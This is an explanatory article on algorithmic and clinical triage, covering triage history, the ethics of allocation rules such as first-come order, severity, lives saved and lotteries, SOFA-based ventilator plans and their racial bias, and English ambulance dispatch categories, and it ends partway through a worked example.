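# Algorithmic triage when an autonomous system cannot help everyone in time

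## What is triage, and when does a machine do it?

Triage means using an established rule to sort people who need help into an order, or into groups, when help is short. For example, if two patients are waiting and only one ambulance is free, a dispatcher has to decide which patient gets it. In algorithmic triage, a computer program does some of the sorting.

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, use the term "resource-constrained situation" for a moment when more patients are waiting for an ambulance than there are ambulances free. They studied these situations in two Swedish regions that have 32 ambulances at peak hours for about 499,000 people. Shortages happen even without a disaster, because emergency calls come in at random and few budgets allow for a service so large that it never runs short, with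 crews idle much of the time.

### From the battlefield to the emergency department

The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and people first used it of farm produce. Iserson and Moskop (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, reserve it for something narrower than rationing in general. On their definition care must be at least modestly scarce, a health worker must assess each patient, usually in a brief examination, and the worker must follow an established plan instead of deciding ad hoc. A computer program meets the last condition easily. The middle one is harder, because Iserson and Moskop have a face-to-face encounter in mind, and a program that ranks callers from a nurse's typed notes never meets anyone. (Neither does a telephone dispatcher, so the definition was under some strain before computers came into it.)

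Most scholars credit the first formal system to Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's army. Armies of the time commonly left the wounded where they fell until the battle ended, a delay of 24 to 36 hours according to Turner and Shah (2024) in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*. Larrey's horse-drawn "flying ambulances" cut it to about one hour at their best. His rule was to treat the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction", and put off the lightly wounded. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson added that surgeons should also put off those whose wounds would probably kill them with or without an operation. The biography *The Life and Work of Nikolai Ivanovich Pirogov (1810-1881)* credits the first triage system to Pirogov, a Russian surgeon, instead of Larrey. During the Crimean War, Pirogov also set apart the hopeless, whom he left to the priest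 and the nurses. Modern plans call such casualties expectant, meaning that they are unlikely to survive with the resources at hand.

Early in the American Civil War, the Union army had no uniform method for sorting the wounded. Walt Whitman, who dressed wounds for Union troops, described men who lay waiting their turn, whatever their condition. This is first-come order, which means helping people in the order they ask or rescuers find them. After a disastrous first year, the army's medical corps greatly reduced deaths. It introduced triage together with front-line care and an ambulance service, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from triage.

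The term spread during the First World War, along with a disagreement about the purpose of the sorting. One surgical manual told surgeons to let a patient in urgent need wait if a dozen others could be treated in the time his operation would take. Other planners wanted the lightly wounded treated first, because they could soon fight again. For the same reason, when the first penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, US military physicians gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who could then return to duty, and not to soldiers with infected wounds.

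Civilian hospitals adopted triage late. Iserson and Moskop date the first systematic description of triage in civilian emergency departments to 1964. In a US emergency department today, a nurse typically picks out the most urgent patients, and staff see the rest in order of arrival.

### Severity, urgency and savability

Larrey wanted the dangerously wounded treated first because they would otherwise die within hours. This reason conflates three properties that often occur together on a battlefield but often do not in a queue of emergency calls.

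Severity is how bad a person's condition is now. *Development and validation of a score to identify in the Emergency Department* (Challen, Bradburn and Goodacre, 2015) gives the example of a patient with metastatic cancer, who is severely ill but may lose nothing by waiting an hour. Urgency is how fast a person's chances fall during the wait. The paper's example is facial angioedema, a sudden swelling that can close the airway, so minutes matter even for someone who was well that morning. Savability is how much help raises a person's chance of survival. A patient with failing kidneys who will die without dialysis and live with it is highly savable, even if the dialysis can wait until the evening. Wilson's fatally wounded sailor is in severe condition and worsening fast, but he is not savable because surgery would change nothing.

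Challen and colleagues treat savability as part of urgency, since they count treatment as urgent only if acting in time can prevent the harm. A dispatcher is better off separating the two, because a choice between two patients may depend on whether help will work or on how long it can wait.

The distinctions matter in practice because severity is the obvious thing to teach a program. Hospitals record deaths, so it is easy to build a risk score, which estimates how likely a patient is to do badly. Challen and colleagues tested whether such a score would also find the patients whom fast treatment could help. Using records of people who came by ambulance to one hospital in Sheffield in 2008, they built one score to predict death within seven days and another to predict potential to benefit. They counted patients as having potential to benefit if they survived after a possibly life-saving treatment,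 or died without doctors having decided to limit their care.

Level of consciousness was the only variable used in both scores. The score for death also used age, breathing rate, diastolic blood pressure, oxygen level, temperature and existing lung disease, while the score for benefit added pulse and systolic blood pressure. Age predicted who would die but not who would benefit from a faster response. A service that ranked callers by their risk of death would therefore tend to move older patients up the queue, whether or not a faster ambulance could do more for them.

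The evidence is thin in places. The benefit score was based on 398 patients, of whom 79 survived after a possibly life-saving treatment, 5 died potentially preventable deaths and 15 died deaths that the study classed as inevitable. In a second group of 227 patients, the score ranked a patient who could benefit above one who could not about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Challen and colleagues also used receiving a treatment as a proxy for benefiting from it, and did not judge whether the treatment had helped in each case. Still, the two lists of predictors differ enough to show that a good severity score is not necessarily a good urgency score.

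### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage is ranking someone as less urgent than they are, and over-triage is ranking someone as more urgent than they are. Under-triage harms the misranked patient, who gets slower or lesser care while their condition worsens. Over-triage can harm the misranked patient too, since *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* points out that needless tests and treatments can do harm, but it mostly harms other people. A crew that is busy with a sprained ankle is not available for the next cardiac arrest. The people harmed this way are hard to trace afterwards, because the file of a patient who waited too long will seldom mention the less urgent case that occupied the crew.

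*The Norwegian national trauma registry* gives an idea of how common the first error is. In 2023, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients in Norway (24%) reached hospital without a trauma team there to receive them. The rate was higher for women (29.7%) than for men (21.7%). Of the 254, 38 died. Of those 38, 36 were older than 64 and 37 had been in a low-energy fall, a kind of accident that sounds minor over the telephone.

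It is harder to establish whether under-triage itself kills people. An earlier study, *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, found that 19% of under-triaged patients died within 30 days, against 16% of correctly triaged ones, a difference that chance could explain. After adjustment for injury severity, the odds of death were 2.34 times as high in the under-triaged group. The study did not adjust for age or frailty, however, so if its under-triaged patients resembled those in the Norwegian registry, some of the excess may be due to those factors rather than to the care they missed.

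Planners usually tolerate much more over-triage than under-triage. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* cites earlier studies that considered rates of 50% over-triage and 5% under-triage acceptable. That preference makes sense when there are spare crews, but less so in a mass-casualty event, when over-triage uses up limited resources and could lower overall survival, according to *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*.

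A more cautious service will under-triage fewer patients but over-triage more. Better assessment may reduce both errors. In the trauma-centre study, paramedics under-triaged 17% of patients and over-triaged 66%, while anaesthetists under-triaged 2% and over-triaged 35%. The anaesthetists went to more serious cases, so skill may not account for the whole gap, but designers of triage software hope for this kind of improvement.

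### Five steps, and a program for each

Any triage system has to find the people who need help, assess them, rank them, send help, and rank them again as their condition or the available help changes. A program can do any of these steps while people do the others.

Finding is the step that is easiest to forget. For an ambulance service it mostly means answering the telephone. After an explosion it means searching, and the drones and robots in a competition described in DARPA_PLACEHOLDER

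*Transforming Combat Casualty Care*, a page from the US military's research agency, DARPA, describes systems that pick out casualties for medics to examine. People the systems never find are not ranked. Iserson and Moskop cite a review of US disasters in which most casualties bypassed triage at the scene because bystanders drove them straight to hospital.

Most research on emergency calls has focused on assessment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven focused on recognising or classifying a patient's condition, for instance by detecting cardiac arrest during the call. Five focused on supporting dispatch decisions, such as which request should come first or which route an ambulance should take.

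Sending help is a separate job from ranking patients, and software can do it without judging them. In a specification, NHS England (2024) asks for systems that automatically send the nearest available ambulance to calls that a person or another system has already placed in the two most serious categories.

Re-triage, or ranking again, continues for as long as anyone is waiting. SECAmb's *Dispatch Standard Operating Procedure* (2026), the rulebook of the ambulance service for south-east England, requires dispatchers to keep reviewing each incident until a crew is with the patient, and to divert vehicles from less serious incidents to more serious ones. When there are more incidents than vehicles, a dispatcher can ask a clinician to help rank the incidents by clinical urgency instead of time of call.

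Under the EU's AI Act, systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch responders, set dispatch priorities or triage patients are classed as high-risk, according to EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. Machine-learning papers such as *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) also use "algorithmic triage" for a different problem, deciding which cases a model handles and which it passes to a human.

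### Advising, ranking and acting

How much influence a program has on triage depends on which step it performs and how its output is used. It has the least influence when it advises, offering a judgement about a case for a person to decide. It has more when it ranks a queue that people work through and can reorder. It has the most when it acts, sending or withholding help without anyone approving the individual case.

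The dispatch risk score in the Swedish trial falls between advising and ranking. It marks the patient with the highest score among those the dispatcher has selected, and the dispatcher confers with the nurses before sending the ambulance. A casualty-finding drone goes a little further because it directs medics to some people before others, though the medics still examine the casualties themselves. If the drone chooses its own search path, it also determines who comes to the medics' attention first, though this does not look like ranking.

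A general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, belongs at the advising end, but it usually advises the patient rather than a professional. It receives one person's account and has no information about others waiting for care. If it wrongly suggests waiting until morning, no dispatcher or nurse checks the advice before the patient follows it.

Most deployed systems advise or rank. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, describes AI in emergency call centres as a decision-support tool that is gradually coming into use. SECAmb tells its dispatchers to use software suggestions as an aid alongside the map, and warns them: "Do not click and forget". Its dispatchers review even the automatic allocations for the most serious calls and can amend them.

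Systems that act do exist in narrow roles. An AI call-taker in Lake County, Indiana, has handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Knutsson's *AI may answer some New Orleans 911 calls* (2026) reports that an AI system there takes calls about car crashes the centre already knows about, but only when human call-takers are busy. The OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database with a machine-written summary, adds that the city had not informed callers.

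Deciding that a call is a duplicate, or not an emergency, is an assessment, although these roles look safe because the hard comparison between patients seems to be over before the program starts. A caller near a known crash may be reporting a second crash, or a driver who has just stopped breathing. If the program files that call as a repeat, it under-triages someone before any human call-taker has heard the call.

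<!-- Editor: delete the stray "DARPA_PLACEHOLDER" in the paragraph on finding people; the correct source marker follows it. -->

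## Which principles could decide who is helped first?

Even a program that assessed every patient correctly would need a rule for ranking them. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue that biomedical facts determine a patient's prognosis, but deciding how to respond to it requires ethical judgement. They review eight principles, mainly for allocating organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds. Four matter most when people in a queue need help now: helping whoever arrived first, treating the most severe cases first, saving the most lives (the aim behind ranking by savability), and holding a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance.

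An invented example shows how much these rules can differ. One crew treats one patient at a time, and each treatment takes 10 minutes. Four patients called in the order A, B, C, D. A might have a broken wrist, B a massive head injury, C heavy bleeding and D a slower internal bleed. Their chances of survival depend on when treatment starts.

| Patient | At once | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | After 30 minutes |
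|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| B | 10% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| D | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The expected number of survivors under a given order is the sum of the four chances of survival. In first-come order, treatment starts at once for A, after 10 minutes for B, after 20 for C and after 30 for D, so the sum is 0.99 + 0.04 + 0.20 + 0.70 = 1.93.

| Rule | Order | Expected survivors | B's chance |
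|---|---|---|---|
| First-come | A, B, C, D | 1.93 | 4% |
| Best odds first | A, D, C, B | 2.09 | 0% |
| Lottery | random | 2.25 on average | 3.5% on average |
| Severity first | B, C, D, A | 2.39 | 10% |
| Most lives saved | C, D, then A and B in either order | 2.69 | 0% |

The crew and the patients are the same in every row, yet the choice of rule is worth about three-quarters of a life.

### First-come order

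First-come order needs almost no information about the patients, and doctors don't have to take a ventilator from one person to give it to a newcomer. The American Thoracic Society, which represents lung and intensive-care specialists, has defended it for intensive-care beds as a "natural lottery". It would be equivalent to a lottery if arrival time had nothing to do with a patient's condition. Averaged over every possible order of arrival, first-come order saves 2.25 patients, the same as a lottery. It does worse in the example only because A and B happened to call before C.

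Persad and colleagues reply that the order of arrival is not random. People who are well off hear about help sooner, travel faster and do not have to fit the queue around a job or child care. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (March 2020), Emanuel, Persad and colleagues add that the rule would favour people who live near a hospital and shut out those who fell ill late, perhaps because they had followed public health advice. They accept first-come, first-served for kidneys, where the shortage is permanent and patients can survive for a time without a transplant. An emergency telephone line removes the advantage of faster travel but not all the unfairness, since a person who collapses alone will reach the queue later than one with family in the room.

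### Severity first

Helping the sickest first matches a strong intuition that people close to death should take priority. Persad and colleagues also report a more careful argument for it, that the sickest are probably the worst off overall because healthier patients may recover unaided or may be saved later.

Persad and colleagues object that the sickest-first rule ignores what happens after treatment. Liver transplants, for example, work less well in the sickest patients. They also object to the rule's assumption that patients who are passed over now can be treated later. If a hospital gives its only liver to the person who is sickest today, someone whose disease progresses more slowly may be just as ill next year and find no liver left. Being sickest at a given moment is then a matter of timing. Persad and colleagues would drop the principle altogether.

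That verdict seems too harsh for ambulances. Livers are always scarce, whereas a busy crew usually becomes free again within the hour, so patients who can wait often get their turn. In the example, severity first ranks second, with 2.39 expected survivors, because leaving A until last doesn't lower A's chance of survival. Its mistake is treating B first, which gives B a 10% chance but lowers C's from 80% to 50% and D's from 90% to 80%.

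### Saving the most lives

Persad and colleagues think that the principle of saving the most lives hardly needs a defence, because each life is valuable and a planner who counts lives does not have to judge whose life is worth more. But they object that other things are rarely equal. They ask whether to save one 20-year-old who could live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who could live another 10 years each. Choosing the three would save more lives but half as many years of life, and they do not think that either count settles the matter. They recommend a mixture of principles that gives younger people priority and includes both the number of lives saved and a lottery.

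In the pandemic paper, Emanuel and colleagues put saving lives first and used years of life only to choose between patients with similar chances of survival. They therefore argued that doctors may take a ventilator away from a patient, even without consent, to give it to a newcomer with a better prognosis.

It is easy to mistake this principle for "treat whoever is likeliest to survive". Best odds first does worse than a lottery in the example, because it sends the crew to A, whose chance is 99% whether treatment starts now or in half an hour. Measuring savability takes two numbers for each patient, the chance with help and the chance without. The table has no column for patients who never get help, but the 30-minute column is a rough stand-in. By that measure immediate treatment adds 75 percentage points for C, 25 for D, 10 for B and nothing for A. Ranking by the gain gives C, D, B, A, which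 is one of the two best orders. (This shortcut can fail, and finding the best order for a long queue is a scheduling problem in its own right.)

Emanuel and colleagues give priority to people who could recover if treated, over those who would probably die anyway and those who would probably recover without treatment. This rule, savability, differs from choosing the people with the best odds of surviving with treatment. The two rules agree only when everyone in the queue would die without help, because each person's chance of surviving with treatment then equals the gain from treating them.

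### Equal chances and the argument over numbers

A lottery is practical because it is quick and hard to corrupt, and it needs little knowledge of the patients. It also stops a trivial difference between two people from deciding who lives. Persad and colleagues object that a pure lottery would choose at random between someone who stands to gain 40 years and someone who stands to gain four months.

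*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) argues that the number of people who can be saved is not in itself a reason to help one group over another. Taurek imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug. One patient, David, needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. Most people think he should save the five because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek objects that each death is a loss to the person who dies, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's, just as many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. If he had no special tie to any of the six, he would toss a coin to give each of them a 50% chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

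Taurek also argues that if the drug belonged to David, few people would say that David must give it up and die. He infers that a bystander who owned the drug could also choose to save David, and so has no duty to save the five.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) rejects that inference. David may keep the drug because his own life is at stake, but the bystander's is not. Without that distinction, Parfit argues, a rescuer who loses nothing either way would be free to save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. Taurek accepts this consequence, but most people would not, and it gives anyone designing a triage rule a strong reason to doubt the premise.

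Parfit also defends adding up losses. A person can sensibly judge that having fifty headaches over a year would be worse than having one migraine, even though they never feel all fifty at once. Parfit sees no reason why suffering can be added up within one life but not across several. He writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," and so denies that saving the larger group shows unequal concern.

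Others agree with Taurek to varying degrees. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, holds that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a coin toss when the groups are almost the same size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001. On this view the numbers still count, but the fairness of the toss can outweigh one extra life.

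The most useful part of Taurek's paper for a public service is an exception he makes to his own view. A volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few at the south, and the captain of the only Coast Guard ship must choose where to go first. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to go north. The ship is not the captain's own, and everyone on the island has an equal claim on it. If none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they could all agree in advance to a policy of saving the most people, because it gives each of them the best chance of rescue. This justifies going north without claiming that many deaths are worse than a few.

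The agreement breaks down if people know which group they will be in. Permanent residents of the south would be paying for a ship that always sails north first, and Taurek thinks they could fairly insist on equal shares in its use, a lower price or compensation. Parfit would choose compensation. He argues that if the unfairness of paying and getting nothing required a coin toss, we would also have to toss a coin between saving five people's lives and saving David's umbrella. He thinks it would be better for the five to pay David's share.

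### What patient B could say

An ambulance is more like the Coast Guard ship than like a private supply of a drug. A resident who is equally likely to be any of the four patients has a 67% chance of survival under the order that saves the most lives, compared with 56% under a lottery and 48% in first-come order. A sensible resident would choose the order that saves the most lives, knowing that it gives B no chance, and the service can tell B's family that B would have chosen it too.

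B has a good answer if B could have predicted this. People whose chronic illness lowers their odds in any emergency, or who live an hour from the nearest ambulance station, are in the position of Taurek's southerners. They can predict that a policy of saving the most lives will tend to pass them over, and it is hard to see why they would agree to it on the same terms as everyone else.

B could also ask to be helped second instead of first. In the order C, B, D, A, the expected number of survivors falls only from 2.69 to 2.63, and B has a 4% chance of survival instead of none. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst off might accept this order. D might object, since D's chance would fall by 10 percentage points to raise B's by 4.

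A believer in equal chances would go further and draw lots for the whole order, which would lower the expected number of survivors by 0.44. The lottery would give each patient an equal chance of going first, but not of surviving. A would still have a 99% chance of survival, D about 84%, C about 39% and B 3.5%. Taurek's coin toss equalises chances of survival because his drug saves whoever gets it. With these four patients, equalising them would mean lowering everyone's chance to B's. Parfit calls bad luck like B's a natural injustice, which a coin toss can transfer to someone else but cannot remove. He grants that a toss is worth something when nothing is lost by it, as would be true here in choosing between A and B after the crew has treated C and D, but by then it is too late to help B.

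The most serious objection for a real service is that B's 10% chance is only an estimate. If the estimate is too low, the service has abandoned a patient it could have saved.

### Ventilator plans and the SOFA score

The Covid-19 pandemic led many hospitals and US states to put such estimates into written rules. Their plans for a severe shortage, known as crisis standards of care, usually replaced first-come order with a ranking by likelihood of survival. Most estimated that likelihood with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used SOFA.

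SOFA scores the failure of each of six organ systems (lungs, heart and circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and nervous system) from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 24. A plan then sorts the totals into tiers and gives priority to patients with the lowest scores. Miller, Han and colleagues compared three widely copied versions in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021).

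| Plan developed in | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 12 or more |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 12 or more |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 15 or more |

A patient with a score of 7 would therefore be in the top tier in New York and Maryland but in the second tier in Pennsylvania. (The Pennsylvania and Maryland plans also moved some patients down for serious chronic illness.)

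These tiers rank patients by their odds of surviving with treatment. That is defensible if the plan covers only people who need life support, because most of them would die without it, so their odds with treatment are close to their savability. The approach fails if the queue includes patients who could manage without a ventilator, since they will tend to have low scores and go to the front. It also fails if the odds estimated from the score are wrong.

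### How accurate was the score?

Sherak and colleagues quote a warning from SOFA's designers that the score was "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications". *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* cites a study that measured SOFA in patients with Covid-19 pneumonia before they went onto a ventilator. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the patient who died had the higher score 59% of the time, while guessing would pick the right patient 50% of the time.

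Sherak and colleagues found that SOFA's figure for predicting death was 68% among 2,648 patients admitted with Covid-19 to five hospitals in the north-eastern United States, compared with 80% for age alone. Many guidelines treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that survival was unlikely, but only a third of the patients who scored that high died. In a separate group of 75,601 intensive-care patients from before the pandemic, SOFA did better than age, by 74% to 63%. A hospital that had tested the score on its usual patients would therefore have had good reason to trust it, but the score would have misled staff when Covid-19 arrived.

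More elaborate plans had trouble identifying the patients most likely to die. In *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality*, de Matos, Roepke and colleagues (2026) applied two of them to the records of 992 ventilated Covid-19 patients in São Paulo, of whom 58% died. A US model that combined SOFA with age and chronic illness scored 73%, and the Brazilian intensive-care society's model scored 67%. Neither was of real use for identifying patients with a risk of death above 80%, the group a triage plan is most likely to turn away. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same patients. One put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest tier and the other put 8.9% there, and the two groups were substantially different, so whether a patient was placed in that tier would have depended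 on which guideline the hospital had adopted.

### Racial disparities

Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They found that the score overestimated Black patients' risk of death. Black and White patients had the same median score, and almost equal shares of each group fell into Pennsylvania's top tier, but 2.7% of Black patients in that tier died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. Some Black patients in lower tiers therefore belonged in a higher one.

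To find out how many Black patients would be wrongly passed over, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, which matched their odds of death to those of White patients. In a severe shortage, when only the top tier gets a ventilator, Pennsylvania's plan would have wrongly passed over Black patients in 2,601 of 16,688 stays (15.6%). In a mild shortage the number fell to 379, which was still more than half of all the Black patients the plan would have excluded. One likely contributor is creatinine, a waste product in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney function. Black patients have higher levels on average than White patients whose kidneys work equally well.

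These patients fell ill before Covid-19, and the evidence from the pandemic is mixed. During one regional surge, staff scored 498 intensive-care patients in case they had to ration care. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* reports that the proportion of Black patients placed in the lowest-priority group was nearly twice that of all other patients. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* reports that in another health system, Black patients had higher SOFA scores but no significant difference in hospital deaths, as one would expect if the score exaggerated their risk.

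Sherak and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between Black and White Covid-19 patients in the accuracy of the score, or in death rates at scores of 3 and above. Their study included 673 Black patients, so it could have missed a gap as small as the one Miller and colleagues found. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that Black patients in the same hospitals were more likely to score 6 or more, so even a perfectly accurate score would have given more of them low priority. Miller and colleagues discuss two remedies that do not depend on a better score. A hospital could reserve some ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas, or use a measure of social disadvantage to break ties.

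### What defenders reply

Defenders of saving the most lives can argue that a bad score should be repaired and does not discredit the aim. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), including Persad, tried this in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*. Using the records of 7,660 patients on life support, most of them with Covid-19, they added age to SOFA, counting each decade past age 18 as 2.6 SOFA points. In the hospitals they held back for testing, accuracy rose from 54% to 62%. SOFA alone had predicted death rates of 13% for patients under 40 and 14% for those over 80, but the actual rates were 5% and 31%.

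The repair did less to correct predictions for Black patients. In the test hospitals, their predicted death rate fell from 13.6% to 13.4%, while their actual rate was 12.0%. Using age also faces a legal obstacle, because many states had removed it from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Data from the pre-pandemic patients that Sherak and colleagues studied suggest that a heavy weight on age, tuned to Covid-19, could be wrong for the next disaster.

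Another reply is that even a crude score is better than none. In *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Bartenschlager, Brunner and colleagues (2024) simulated a full 60-bed intensive-care unit using the records of 1,083 German patients. The simulated doctors could move patients out of the unit to make room for others, which a 2022 German law prohibited once treatment had begun. With random or first-come selection, 22.6% to 24.1% of the patients in the unit died. With a different severity score, SAPS II, as few as 5.7% died in the most crowded scenario.

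This is weaker support than it looks, because the simulation counts only deaths inside the unit. It leaves out patients whom the policy removes or refuses, so choosing patients with the best odds of survival lowers the death rate whether or not intensive care helps them. A unit full of patients like A would report a death rate of 1% even if intensive care saved none of them.

Emanuel and colleagues had already argued that, under time pressure, random selection is better than fine distinctions among patients with roughly similar prognoses. Hermsen and colleagues found that New York's three SOFA tiers were 51% accurate in their test hospitals. With a score that weak, following Emanuel and colleagues' advice would mean drawing lots among most of the patients who need a ventilator.

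## How do ambulance services decide who gets the next ambulance?

An English ambulance service ranks callers by severity, then mostly by time of call, and then looks for the nearest suitable vehicle. In an invented example of how these rules fit together, a woman dials 999 because her 58-year-old husband has chest pain and is sweating.

### From the first question to a category

The call-taker first checks whether the husband could die within minutes. Every ambulance trust in England must use a national set of "pre-triage questions" to identify the most serious calls earliest, according to NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), which sets the rules for measuring response times. The husband is awake and breathing, so the call-taker moves on to a longer script.

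*Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2023) divides most of the world's dispatch systems into two groups. In the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) and its variants, which originated in North America, the call-taker reads out scripted questions and the answers determine a priority level. In Criteria-Based Dispatch, which Nordic and other European countries use, the call-taker asks about signs and symptoms and follows guidelines on how to respond. English ambulance trusts use either MPDS or NHS Pathways, the health service's own tool.

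An MPDS code combines a number for the main complaint, a letter for the priority level (from Omega and Alpha at the bottom to Echo at the top) and another number for the finding that determined that level. The husband's code starts with 10, for chest pain, and his sweating helps determine the letter. The system uses no machine learning, and the same answers always give the same code.

The service then uses the code to put the call in one of four categories, which NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2026) labels life-threatening, emergency, urgent and less urgent. A suspected heart attack normally goes into Category 2. The table compares the national standards with the times for July 2026 in NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026).

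| Category | Standard, average | July 2026, average | Standard, 9 in 10 calls | July 2026, 9 in 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | 7 min | 8 min | 15 min | 14 min |
| 2, emergency | 18 min | 30 min | 40 min | 1 h 1 min |
| 3, urgent | none | 1 h 51 min | 2 h | 4 h 20 min |
| 4, less urgent | none | 2 h 25 min | 3 h | 5 h 37 min |

Callers with more serious emergencies wait much less, but the services met only one of the six standards. Responses were slower in July than in the spring. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) for April reported the quickest Category 2 average since April 2021. The government is asking for less than the formal standard for now. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* sets a target Category 2 average of 25 minutes for 2026/27 and a return to 18 minutes by the end of 2028/29. Four of England's ten ambulance trusts already expect to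 miss this year's headline target, according to HSJ's *Trusts expect to miss emergency care target*.

Callers can wait longer than the published times suggest. For Categories 2 to 4, the clock starts when the call-taker reaches a code, when the dispatcher assigns a vehicle, or 240 seconds after the call connects, whichever comes first. The husband's recorded wait may therefore leave out nearly four minutes of questions. The clock also usually restarts when a clinician's reassessment or a later call moves a patient into a higher category, which can hide a much longer wait. If a patient waits 50 minutes in Category 3, gets worse, moves up to Category 2 and sees a crew 15 minutes later, the official response time is 15 minutes. The published times therefore leave out much of the delay for patients whom the first call under-triaged.

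### First come, first served within a category

Severity decides between categories, even if that means diverting an ambulance that is already on its way to someone else.

Within a category, the usual rule is that the earliest call gets the next ambulance. SECAmb has the option of ranking calls by clinical urgency instead, which implies that time of call is the default. The national rules also suggest this, since a Category 2 call that leaves the queue for a clinician's review goes back to its "original position in the priority ordering".

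First-come order therefore decides a large share of cases. In February 2026, 372,001 of England's 737,526 ambulance incidents were in Category 2, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026). If the husband's call comes in at 10:05, he will normally wait behind a Category 2 patient who called at 10:00, even if that patient could safely wait another hour. HSJ (2026) reported in February that Jason Killens, who chairs the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives, had raised the idea of splitting Category 2 into more and less urgent calls, though the association had not formally proposed it.

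Services already use clinicians to separate some of these calls. For Category 2 codes on an approved list, the service holds back the ambulance for up to five minutes while a clinician checks whether the patient might do as well with a telephone assessment. If so, the service holds the call for another ten minutes, then returns it to the queue if nobody has done the assessment. NHS England told HSJ that these reviews cut ambulance journeys by 4% in a pilot, with no adverse incidents (*National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys*).

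Under extreme pressure, the two limits rise to 10 and 30 minutes. A Category 2 patient could then spend 40 minutes in review before becoming eligible for an ambulance, more than twice the standard for the average response time. The delay does little harm if no ambulance was free anyway, since the patient keeps their place, but it can do serious harm if one was free and the patient was having a heart attack.

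### The nearest suitable vehicle

Once the husband reaches the front of the queue, the dispatcher chooses a vehicle. Sending the closest idle one is an intuitive and widespread approach, according to *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a 2026 review. The vehicle also has to suit the patient. In Poland, for example, basic ambulances carry paramedics or nurses, and specialist ones add a doctor. A simulator in *Supporting Fair and Efficient Emergency Medical Services in a Large Heterogeneous Region* first uses the urgency of the call to select suitable types of vehicle, then compares distances.

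Dispatchers can use the nearest-vehicle rule to choose among free ambulances for a patient, and first-come order to choose which waiting patient gets the next free ambulance. The two rules can conflict when several patients are waiting. If a crew finishes a job three minutes from a new Category 2 caller and 20 minutes from one who has waited longer, first-come order sends the crew to the more distant caller. Always choosing the nearest patient would save driving time, but someone in a remote village might be passed over repeatedly.

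Dispatchers often have few ambulances to choose from because so many are at hospitals. In July 2026, English crews took 388,469 patients to emergency departments and spent an average of 28 minutes handing each one over. That is equivalent to having about 245 ambulances at hospitals day and night, unavailable for other calls under any dispatch rule.

### When the nearest ambulance is the wrong one

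Sending the nearest ambulance gives the current caller the fastest response, but it can make the service slower overall by leaving a more distant ambulance for the next caller.

Suppose a town has a busy zone that produces 80% of the calls and a quiet zone that produces 20%. Each zone has one ambulance, which reaches callers in its own zone in 5 minutes and callers in the other zone in 20. Someone calls from near the boundary, 6 minutes from the busy zone's ambulance and 8 minutes from the quiet zone's. A second call will come in before the first crew is free.

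If the dispatcher sends the busy zone's ambulance, only the quiet zone's is left, and the second caller waits an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 minutes. Sending the quiet zone's ambulance instead reduces that average to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 minutes.

| Ambulance sent first | First caller's wait | Second caller's average wait | Average for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy zone's (nearest) | 6 min | 17 min | 11.5 min |
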